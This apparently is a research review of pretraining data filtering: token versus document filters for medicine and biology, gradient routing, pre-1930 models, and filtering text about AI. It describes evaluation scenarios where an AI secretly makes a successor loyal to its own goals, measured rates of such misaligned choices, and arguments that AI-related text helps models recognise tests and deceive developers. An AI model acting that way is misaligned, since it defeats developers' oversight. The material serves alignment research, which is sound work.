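Knowing related concepts helps a model infer conclusions that follow from general principles, but not arbitrary details such as a bacterium's name. Knowledge of a dangerous procedure falls between these cases, because chemistry and biology limit which steps could work, but people normally find out which ones do by experiment. Even a model trained on excellent textbooks might propose several plausible routes without being able to tell which would succeed.

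All of these tests measure what a model infers without writing out its reasoning. Current models commonly reason at length before they answer, and can look things up if a developer gives them a search engine. A model that has read about infection and about raw meat may never connect them during training, but may well do so when a user asks why cooks keep separate knives. The third premise therefore holds less well for what a model can work out when asked than for what it already knows. If a fact follows from the remaining text in a few steps, the filter only makes the model do some extra reasoning.

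### Subliminal learning

Text can also pass on a trait that no reader could infer from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or very similar parameters, so that training one to imitate the other's numbers also moved it towards the other's preferences. When the two models came from different families, the preference generally did not transfer. Web pages written by people don't meet this condition, so subliminal learning gives no reason to think a model could learn about salmonella from a page on pumps and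 lamps. Subliminal learning matters more if a developer trains a filtered model on text generated by an unfiltered model with the same starting parameters, because a filter based on the text's content would find nothing to remove.

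## Filtering whole documents compared with filtering the mentions

If passing mentions teach a model much about a subject, a model trained without them should know less about it than one trained with only whole documents removed. Rathi and Radford made this comparison for medicine, training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Some models trained on all the text, some on only the pages that a document filter kept, and others on every page with the medical words masked or removed.

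### Labelling and hiding single words

To filter by token, a developer first needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal numbers into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of text. They had one language model describe the features and another pick out the medical descriptions, which left 600 features. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). They then added neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was even slightly active, and repeated this until there were no more to add.

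Running this on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to an illness or a computer program. The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. For the document filter, they trained a second classifier on a language model's labels for whole documents.

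They then tried two kinds of token filtering. The first, loss masking, multiplies each token's loss by a mask m, which is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other:

loss = average of mᵢ × −ln(probability of token i, given the tokens before it)

On the hydroponics page, the model still reads "salmonella" but is not trained to predict it. The second method, token removal, also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

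| Method | What the model reads on the hydroponics page | What it trains to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The whole page, because the page passes the filter | Every word |
| Loss masking | The whole page | Every word except the medical ones |
| Token removal | The page with placeholders for the medical words | Every word except the placeholders |

Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model can still learn about a masked word from the text that follows it. If a masked mention of salmonella is followed by "so we sell it unwashed", the model can lower its loss on that phrase by using the mention. Removing the mention prevents this but leaves a gap in the sentence.

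### How much medicine the models learned

Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical research articles and expressed the effect of a filter as a slowdown in learning:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

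These ratios can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute rose roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A filtered model with a slowdown of 30 predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and one with a slowdown of 7,000 did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably comes from extending the trend below the sizes they tested.

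A moderate difference in loss can produce a very large slowdown, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the unfiltered models' loss is proportional to compute^(−α), then

slowdown = (filtered model's loss ÷ unfiltered model's loss)^(1 ÷ α)

If α is set to 0.05 for illustration, a loss 19% above the unfiltered model's corresponds to a slowdown of about 30-fold, and a loss 56% above it to about 7,000-fold. Token removal clearly had the larger effect, but the slowdowns don't mean that it removed over 200 times as much medical knowledge.

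The two methods were closer on exam questions. Rathi and Radford could test only their largest models on these, because the smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. On multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, all the filtered models scored around chance, though token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on the US exam. It also lowered them more on a broader set of medical questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but neither method noticeably affected other subjects.

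The models also answered commonly searched health questions, and another language model judged the answers. Token filtering made the answers about three or four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correctness in one part of their paper and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering had a smaller effect on all three measures.

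We would expect roughly this result if the document-filtered model had learned some everyday medicine from passing mentions. Exam questions test details found mostly in documents about medicine, so once those documents are removed, a token filter has little left to remove. The public's questions are more often about illnesses that people also mention in other contexts.

In one printed example, both models were asked how to tell a cold from Covid. The document-filtered model gave nonsensical temperature ranges but also listed coughing, sneezing, a runny nose and difficulty breathing. The model trained with loss masking confused a cold with cold weather and associated Covid with temperatures below freezing. It also attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

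A simple classifier could tell medical tokens from others almost as well from the internal representations of the token-filtered models as from those of the unfiltered model. At the smallest size, however, the classifier was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease when the model had trained on token-filtered text. Such a model may be able to identify a question as medical but lack much of the information needed to answer it.

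That is useful for a developer who wants a model to refuse medical questions. After training on example refusals, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

### Why the gap doesn't measure mentions alone

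Passing mentions don't explain the whole difference between a slowdown of 30 and one of 7,000, because the document filter also missed whole medical documents. Rathi and Radford set each classifier's threshold to get the best balance of precision and recall, so their document filter wasn't designed to catch every medical document. Token filtering hides the medical words in those missed documents as well as the words in mentions, so part of its advantage comes from correcting the document filter's errors.

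The two classifiers also learned from different labels. A language model judged whether each whole document was medical, while the token labels came from features active on single words. The document classifier might treat a page on how cells break down sugar as biology, while the token classifier might label dozens of its tokens as medical. Such differences in what counts as medicine affect the comparison, whether or not the page mentions medicine in passing.

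The methods also leave different amounts of nonmedical text. About half the tokens in the documents that the document filter flagged weren't medical, and the token-filtered models trained on them. Those tokens may have included implicit evidence about medicine, which could make the gap smaller.

Masking also changes the loss directly. Training a model on other words raises their probability, which leaves less for words it never has to predict. Suppose a document-filtered model and a masked model have both learned that raw chicken carries something harmful. The document-filtered model gives "salmonella" a probability of one in a thousand, a loss of 6.9. The masked model has learned the same fact, but it was never trained to produce the word and gives it a probability of one in a million, a loss of 13.8.

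This probably affects the 7,000 figure a good deal, because Rathi and Radford cut unrelated words from their medical test articles and so measured loss mainly on the kind of word that the token filter hides. They acknowledge that masking acts directly on the loss, and they added the question tests as a fairer comparison. In the multiple-choice tests, a model only has to produce a letter, which no filter hides, and token filtering had a much smaller advantage.

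To isolate the effect of mentions, researchers would have to remove them without also removing the missed documents, and keep the loss the same for both models.

### A stricter document filter

Glarou and Jaggi reran the comparison with a document filter that misses far fewer medical documents. They ranked the pages of the same educational web corpus by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, amounting to 20% of all tokens. On a labelled test set, this removed 99% of medical documents, and 45% of the documents removed were medical. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, the kind Rathi and Radford used, the same classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus.

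Token filtering still had the larger effect. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions, without showing it any answer options. The table gives the increase in loss over a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
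| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

At the largest size, document filtering made each token of a correct medical answer about 3.6 times less probable on average, and token filtering made it about 21 times less probable. The token filter hid 20% of all tokens at that size and 15% at the others, which may explain some of the jump in the last row.

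The filter caught about 99% of medical documents, so the ones it missed are a less likely explanation for this gap, though they may still matter. By a rough calculation from the filter's precision and recall, about 9% of the corpus was medical documents. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, so the missed 1% would have left around 19 million tokens of whole medical documents in its training data. The 99% figure also depends on labels from a language model, which did not always agree with the researchers' own.

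The filter's low precision also complicates the comparison. More than half of the documents it removed weren't medical, but their scores were high enough to suggest that many contained medical passages, so the filter probably removed a large number of mentions along with the dedicated documents. The direct effects of masking are still a problem here, because the answers contain medical words that the token-filtered models never trained to produce.

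Glarou and Jaggi also show why loss on medical articles is a poor measure of medical knowledge. They trained the document-filtered models further on medical papers until their loss on other medical papers matched the unfiltered model's, which took only about 100,000 tokens at the largest size. They then tested the 521-million-parameter model on the medical questions, and its loss on the answers had risen slightly, from 1.37 to 1.54 above the unfiltered model's. The model had presumably learned how medical papers are written but not the medicine that the questions tested.

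Their main proposal adds a second defence to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary updates, the training program makes one update that raises the loss on the removed documents that are most clearly medical. This adds about 2% to the computation needed for training. In the largest model, the method increased loss on medical answers by 4.09, more than token filtering did, and on biology answers by only 0.59. The program applied these updates only to dedicated documents, but they affected medical text more widely. They may therefore counteract some of what a model learns from mentions. But raising the loss on medical words also makes a model less likely to write them, even if it still has the knowledge. The model still reached the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after further training on about two million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

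### How much labelling errors matter

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by flipping some of their token labels at random, so that models trained on some medical tokens and ignored some ordinary ones. If the classifier is right with probability a, and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

When *a* is 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. When there were few errors to begin with, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Further errors reduced its effectiveness by smaller and smaller amounts.

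Random flips leave single medical words scattered over many pages, and these fragments are even shorter than a passing mention. The effect of the flips is therefore some evidence that brief fragments can teach a model something. But many of those words were on dedicated medical pages, so they would have included technical terms that rarely appear in mentions.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text, because a large enough model can still learn most other subjects from what remains, though somewhat less well. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

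Token filtering can still be practical when some labels are wrong. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than classifiers trained on token labels. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels was also more accurate than the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way was less accurate than the classifier that supplied its labels.

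Filters can work better on larger models even though larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact, because the slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved less with size than unfiltered models did. A filter can therefore become more effective by this measure while the filtered models learn more medicine.

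Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model could learn from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool supplies. If so, even the relative trend could reverse. They want researchers to test filtering on models with more than 7 billion parameters. If the trend did reverse, they expect filtering to remain useful, because such a model would have to reason at length about the subject before answering. That would give other safeguards more text in which to detect a dangerous request.

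### Biology in articles about other subjects

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared narrow and broad document filters. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used an existing classifier to assign each article to the topic it matched best. The weak filter removed biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. They trained all the models for the same number of updates.

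The strict filter raised the loss on unseen biology articles more than the weak one did, so the model had been learning some biology from the articles in those neighbouring subjects. When the researchers later trained both filtered models on biology, the weak-filter model needed about 85 million biology tokens to match an unfiltered model, and the strict-filter model needed about 92 million. By that measure, removing the extra articles made only a modest difference.

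These articles could have taught the model biology in three ways. Each article had only one label, so a page largely about the immune system might have been labeled medicine and missed as a biology document. A chemistry article might mention an enzyme in passing, or explain a reaction from which the model could infer something about cells. The strict filter removed all three kinds of evidence together, but it kept history and geography articles, where a page on a national park may list its animals.

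A model's loss on biology articles also depends on more than its knowledge of biology. Articles on medicine and chemistry share scientific vocabulary and ways of citing research with biology articles, so training on them helps a model predict biology text even when it learns no biological facts.

The strict filter was also expensive, since it made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the researchers wanted to keep.

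### Confining a subject to part of the model

Shilov and colleagues' main method keeps the text, tries to store what the model learns about the target subject in a small group of parameters, and deletes those parameters after training. It is a version of gradient routing, which Cloud and other researchers introduced in 2024.

Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few parameters in every layer for the target subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, these were one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each position separately. The training program then treats each document according to its label:

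| Label | Parameters the model uses to make its prediction | Parameters the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Other subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The model was trained to work without them on ordinary text, so it should lose little else.

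The unlabelled text matters most for mentions. A passage on salmonella in an unlabelled farming article could change any of the model's parameters. But once the reserved parameters specialise in illness, the model uses them to predict such passages, and the gradient mostly changes those parameters. Cloud and his co-authors had called this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured the updates in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, and found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters, while English text mainly changed the others.

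On Wikipedia, the method raised the loss on biology more than the strict filter did, although the model had trained on all the medical and chemical articles. Its loss on medicine and chemistry was between those of the two filters. The method therefore seems to have absorbed some of the biology in those articles while keeping part of their other content. Training took about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. The losses support the idea that the weak filter had left useful biology in the data, but again not the idea that most of it came from passing mentions.

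### Equivalent exposure

Shilov and colleagues used the bilingual stories to measure how much the model still learned from unlabelled text. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories and different amounts of Spanish, which gave a curve of Spanish loss against Spanish tokens. They could then take any other model's Spanish loss and find the point on the curve with the same loss. The number of tokens at that point is the model's equivalent exposure:

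ordinary model's loss after E target tokens = tested model's loss

In one experiment, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they had deleted the reserved parameters, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

leakage = equivalent exposure ÷ unlabelled target tokens = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

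In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. With ordinary document filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because a model trains on a missed Spanish story just as it would on any other.

The Spanish experiments also show that document filtering is sensitive to missed documents. When the filter missed 1% of the Spanish stories, the model had a clearly lower loss on Spanish than it did with a perfect filter. That 1% was about seven million tokens, less than the estimated 19 million tokens of medical documents that Glarou and Jaggi's strict filter left in. The subjects and model sizes differ too much to compare the effects directly, but the remaining 1% could matter in both cases.

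The leakage figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign tiny probabilities to Spanish words even though it retains some knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the models' outputs, but not when measuring leakage. The models were also very small, and translated children's stories use simple language.

Even so, equivalent exposure would be a useful measure of what passing mentions teach. Suppose researchers train one model on text whose only medical content is passing mentions, and others on the same text with the mentions removed and different amounts of ordinary medical text added. If the first model does as well on a test as the one given five million tokens of medical text, the mentions have an equivalent exposure of five million tokens. This figure could be much higher for questions about common symptoms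 than for questions about drug doses, so it would mean little without a description of the test. Shilov and colleagues measured exposure from whole unlabelled stories, not from mentions.

### A case where document filtering was enough

Results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest the opposite. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword rule kept every page with only one listed term, and one sentence in their paper implies that it also kept pages with two. Yet their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models scored near chance on a test of specialist biology that they used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

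The near-chance result came from a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. This is harder than multiple choice and gives fewer clues. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, but less than a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of the subject. The researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the original benchmark, so the filter had limited knowledge to remove.

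Despite these limits, the result is good evidence that the surviving mentions taught the models little of what the test covered. These models were nearly four times as large as Rathi and Radford's largest, and by some estimates a larger model should have learned more from the remaining text. The filtered models also stayed well behind after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, which makes it less likely that they had the knowledge but didn't show it.

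One reason for the difference from medicine is that the keyword rule catches many mentions as well as dedicated documents. The strictest version removed every page that met the threshold, about 8% of the main corpus, including pages that mentioned the subject only in passing, as its low precision indicates. The experiment therefore tested removing dedicated documents together with many of the pages that mentioned the subject more than once.

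The subjects are also very different. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, more than three quarters of the pages contained at least one medical token, and many of the health questions were about familiar illnesses. O'Brien and colleagues' test covers laboratory methods and the properties of particular viruses, which people seldom explain when they mention a virus in passing.

The filtered models still learned general biology from the remaining text. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the models answered questions about it well. They could understand facts that had been filtered out when someone supplied them, but could not recall or infer those facts on their own.

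## Mentions of AI

Words such as "chatbot" and "machine learning" nearly always refer to AI, so a keyword filter can easily find mentions of AI that use them. But people now use these words in documents on almost any subject. A page on hydroponics might contain a sentence about an AI system that dims the lamps at noon, and a travel diary might contain a complaint about an airline's chatbot.

AI also differs from food poisoning and French because the model is itself an example of the target subject. Text about AI can teach a model facts about AI, expectations of how AI systems behave, and the knowledge that it is an AI itself. Each needs its own test:

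| What a model may learn | A mention that could teach it | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about AI | "The lamps run on an AI system that learns from sensor readings" | Questions about how AI systems work |
| Expectations of how AI behaves | "The chatbot apologised, then lied about my refund" | Choices the model makes when the prompt says it is an AI |
| That it is an AI | "I asked who it was, and it said ChatGPT" | "Who are you, and who made you?" |

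A model can learn facts about AI without learning to answer as an AI. It could explain neural networks correctly and still answer questions as though it were a person, because people wrote most of the answers in its training text.

### A keyword filter for AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on less text about AI changes how it behaves when the prompt says it is an AI. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. A second stage, called midtraining, added 50 billion tokens that included longer documents and multiple-choice questions. Their unfiltered model was the one from *Deep Ignorance* with a new midtraining stage. For the filtered model, they used nine keyword lists to remove pages from both stages.

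The filter removed any page that contained at least one of 221 terms. These included the names of AI companies and safety organisations, fictional machines such as Skynet, and technical terms such as "LLM". The filter used the other five lists in combination, removing a page if it contained, anywhere in its text, both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and one of 336 other words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

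The researchers wanted to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AI misbehaving or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents, and the researchers replaced these with repeats of other pages. Because they designed the lists around the 230 labelled documents, catching those doesn't show how much similar text the filter missed elsewhere.

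The filter caught an article on the ethics of military AI, illustrated with a robot that looks for land mines. It also caught a podcast transcript in which an advertisement for a free networking course is followed by a guest's prediction of endless war with any species as intelligent as ours. Some of the keywords would also remove pages that have little to do with AI. "Transformer", the name of a type of language model, is enough to remove a page about the electricity grid. "Goals" is one of the 336 words, so a football report that mentioned an AI offside system would probably be removed too.

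A page saying that a hotel's robot brings fresh towels would pass the filter if it contained none of the other listed words. Tice and colleagues say that their filter removed most discussion of AI but preserved basic knowledge of it. Judging by the word lists, the surviving mentions should be mostly neutral or friendly and in everyday words.

Many mentions of AI could still be left after filtering. A corpus of this size has about 410 million pages. If one in a hundred contained a neutral mention of AI, the model would train on about 4.1 million mentions, counting those on repeated pages, or roughly 35 in every update. That would be plenty for a model to learn that AI systems answer questions, recognise faces and control machines.

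### How the filtered model behaved

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written from AI safety articles and a textbook. Each question came with a statement that the model was an AI, described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second action is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend.

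The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions, and the filtered model on 31%. On the textbook questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. After further training as assistants, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven standard tests and the filtered model 48%.

Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. The researchers generated documents in which AI systems faced situations like those in the article questions, and these documents made up about 1% of the training text for some unfiltered models. When the documents showed AI behaving badly, misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions but stayed at 40% on the textbook questions. When they showed AI behaving well, misaligned choices fell to 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions.

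These questions measure behaviour, not knowledge. Each one explains the situation, so a model doesn't need to know much about AI to answer. The filtered model might have known as many facts about AI as the unfiltered one but associated AI with better conduct.

Ignorance alone wouldn't explain the result, because a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, and filtering moved the model's rate further from 50%. The filtered model may have relied more on ordinary ideas of good conduct from text about people. On a personality test, however, when told in the prompt that it was an AI, the filtered model answered closer to chance than the other models did. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had a poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

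Part of the gap on the main questions may come from a tendency to pick whichever option comes first, which was strongest in the unfiltered model. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Suppose that a model did this on a fifth of the questions and chose the misaligned action on 31% of the rest. Its measured rate would be

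0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%

A bias of that size would account for about 4 points of the 14-point difference between the two models. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary between training runs.

The experiment can't separate the effect of removing documents about AI from the effect of removing passing mentions. The filter removed about one page in eleven, far more than could plausibly be mainly about AI, and one use of the word "OpenAI" was enough to remove a page. The filter also left neutral mentions in place, so the experiment didn't test a model trained without any mentions of AI.

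Another experiment in the study offers weak evidence about how much mentions matter. Tice and colleagues started from filtered text and added different portrayals of well-behaved AI during midtraining. One set contained about 880 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped far less than documents that directly described an AI's choices, even though the direct documents totaled only about 500 million tokens. The AI was often not the main character in the stories, and the researchers suggest that too much of the text was plot and scenery. But the direct documents also resembled the test questions much more closely, which could explain the difference just as well.

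### Chatbots that name the wrong maker

A model doesn't learn what it is from pretraining alone. When someone asks a pretrained model who made it, the model continues the text with whatever usually followed that question in training. Its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so if OpenAI is the answer in 800 of 1,000 such exchanges, the best probability for OpenAI is 0.8, whichever company is training the model.

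People post chatbots' replies on pages about tax, cooking and homework, and a filter that removes documents mainly about AI would keep those pages. These transcripts may be one reason some models claim to be another company's chatbot. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found this confusion in 7 of 27 models and collected earlier reports of it. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and iFlytek blamed training data that many companies share. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's chatbot Wenxin when users asked in Chinese. GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3, perhaps because its training text mentioned the older model far more often.

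When a model identifies itself as a different model, Li and colleagues blame poor fine-tuning, which leaves it relying on references to other models in its pretraining text. They compared outputs across models and concluded that these models weren't copies of the ones they named. This makes copying less likely, but it doesn't show where the wrong name came from, because the researchers didn't compare training corpora.

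Fine-tuning data is a rival explanation for why models name the wrong developer. If a developer fine-tunes a model on replies from another company's chatbot, some of those replies may name that company. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named another company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and attributes this to fine-tuning data. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both explanations predict this, since the best-known chatbots are likely to appear often both on the web and in fine-tuning data.

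The Gemini-Pro case is hard to explain as deliberate imitation, because Google had little obvious reason to train its model on Baidu's replies. But Chinese web text used in pretraining or fine-tuning could have contained such replies. If the model already names another company's chatbot when tested before fine-tuning, its pretraining text is enough to cause the confusion. Showing that passing transcripts are responsible would also require removing them and training again.

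### Models trained on text from before AI

The simplest way to keep modern AI out of a corpus is to use only text written before it existed. A cut-off date should remove documents about AI, passing mentions of it, and nearly all implicit evidence. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a corpus of Polish from before 1918, lists several models with cut-off dates, including one series with cut-offs from 2011 to 2022 and another with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers built these series for forecasting, since a model can't fairly predict events that its training text describes.

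Older cut-offs remove far more mentions of AI. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. That text could still include stories about artificial beings, such as *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave English the word "robot".

Some later text got in anyway, because libraries misdate some books and publishers add new introductions and footnotes to old ones. Levine and colleagues filtered whole documents using a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but an early version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several of his laws. The larger version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*,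 talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. A model can evidently learn parts of a subject from leaked text without forming a consistent picture of it.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced individual leaks to their probable sources. They trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from Harvard Library books. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. But the library's records date a series by its first volume, so later volumes of old series could pass the filter.

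When the researchers asked when Czecho-Slovakia was founded, TypewriterLM answered 27 November 1918. They found a likely source in a volume of *Mineral resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. One sentence gives the republic's date as 18 October 1918 and lists its provinces. A filter based on dates should have removed the volume, but the sentence mentions Czecho-Slovakia only in passing, in a report about minerals. The model got the year right but gave a different day, as one might expect if it had seen the fact only a few times. However, other late volumes could also have mentioned the republic, and the researchers didn't retrain the model without this one.

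Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several models about events before and after each model's cut-off. The table shows the share of events for which a model gave at least one correct detail that was not in the question.

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
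| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

These rates suggest that little later text got through, but a weak model can also seem free of leaks because it recalls little of its training text. Mr. Chatterbox has only 340 million parameters, so it could have trained on many modern footnotes without this test detecting them. The test might detect more leaks in a more capable model trained on the same text.

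Modern ideas also return when researchers turn such a model into an assistant. Levine and colleagues avoided ordinary chat data because it would teach talkie modern expectations of how an assistant behaves. They first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then had a modern Claude model score talkie's replies. After this training, a smaller version of talkie answered in lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training reply only if its words came from an old source passage or a short list of common function words. But they still used Claude to write some of the instructions that went with those replies.

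### Whether to filter text about AI

The oldest argument for filtering such text is that it contains information a model would need in order to deceive its developers: that it is an AI in training, how training changes it, how tests differ from real use, and what the developers check for. Much of the detailed writing on these topics is on a small number of research sites and forums, so filtering it out would remove little text. Tice and colleagues generally prefer adding good examples over filtering, but they agree that discussions of how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when it is being observed.

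Filtering seems more promising for information about how to recognise a test than for information about AI in general. A news story may mention that a company tests its chatbots before release, but it's unlikely to explain how a chatbot could recognise those tests. A model could still infer some of this from its surroundings, since a test may look artificial. People can also supply missing knowledge in a prompt. Levine and colleagues gave examples of Python programs to the language model talkie, and it wrote a few very simple ones, although its training data was meant to contain nothing about digital computers.

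Supporters of more recent proposals want developers to remove hostile portrayals of AI from training data and add friendly ones. They argue that a model trained on thousands of stories about treacherous machines may act treacherously when a developer tells it that it is a machine.

Filtering is a poor way to keep a model from learning that it is an AI, because developers can tell it so in one sentence during post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This objection is weaker against the other aims of filtering. A model that knows it is an AI doesn't necessarily know how its developers test it, and it may still expect AI systems to behave as they do in its pretraining text.

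Tice and colleagues gave the filtered and unfiltered models identical post-training, then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. The table shows the rates of misaligned choices.

| System prompt | Articles, unfiltered | Articles, filtered | Textbook, unfiltered | Textbook, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about the model | 35% | 31% | 29% | 25% |
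| Says it is an AI assistant | 41% | 31% | 39% | 26% |
| Says it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | 34% | 28% | 31% | 23% |

Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its misaligned choices by 6 points on one set of questions and 10 on the other. The same sentence changed the filtered model's rates by about a point. The statement seems to have made the unfiltered model draw more on what it had learned about AI, which is the opposite of what the objection assumes. But each model was trained only once, and the unfiltered model again had the strongest bias towards the first option.

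Other results from the study weaken the case for removing hostile portrayals. With the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action on 21% of the article questions, less often than the filtered model. The researchers suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to train away later. But when they added these documents only in midtraining, the rate was 42%. Filtering also made little difference when they added documents about well-behaved AI throughout training. The rate with the same prompt was then 9% without the filter and 7% with it.

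A developer who wants a model to behave well may therefore gain more from adding text about AI than from removing it. But adding good examples can't keep a model from learning how its developers test it, so a developer who wants to prevent that would still have to filter out text that explains the tests.

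## Mentions of humans and minds

A filter can find many mentions of AI with a few hundred terms, but it could not find most mentions of people with a list of that length, because writers refer to people with pronouns, names, job titles and verbs such as "think" and "want", in text on almost every subject. Some sentences depend on people without containing any of these words. For example, "Knock before entering" implies one person who will knock and another who doesn't want to be surprised.

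### How often ordinary text refers to people

*Llama 2* (2023) counts the pronouns in the English training text for one of Meta's language models. *BeanCounter* (2024) gives the same counts for the dataset of company filings it introduces, whose text is much more formal. Both papers give some figures as shares of only the documents that contain any pronoun of a given type. The table converts these to shares of all documents.

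| Pronouns | Llama 2 training text | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including "it" | 94% | 94% |
| "He", "she", "they" and related forms | 75% | 68% |
| "I", "me", "my" and related forms | 67% | 65% |
| "You" and "your" | 58% | 41% |
| "He" and related forms | 38% | 33% |
| "She" and related forms | 21% | 20% |

The top row overstates how many documents refer to people, because "it" usually refers to a thing and "they" sometimes does. But "I" nearly always refers to a person, and about two thirds of documents contain "I" or a related form, even among company filings.

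Words that describe people directly are much rarer. Terms for nationality, such as "American", appeared in about 15% of the Llama 2 documents, and terms for religion in about 8%. A filter built from such terms would miss most of the documents that refer to someone.

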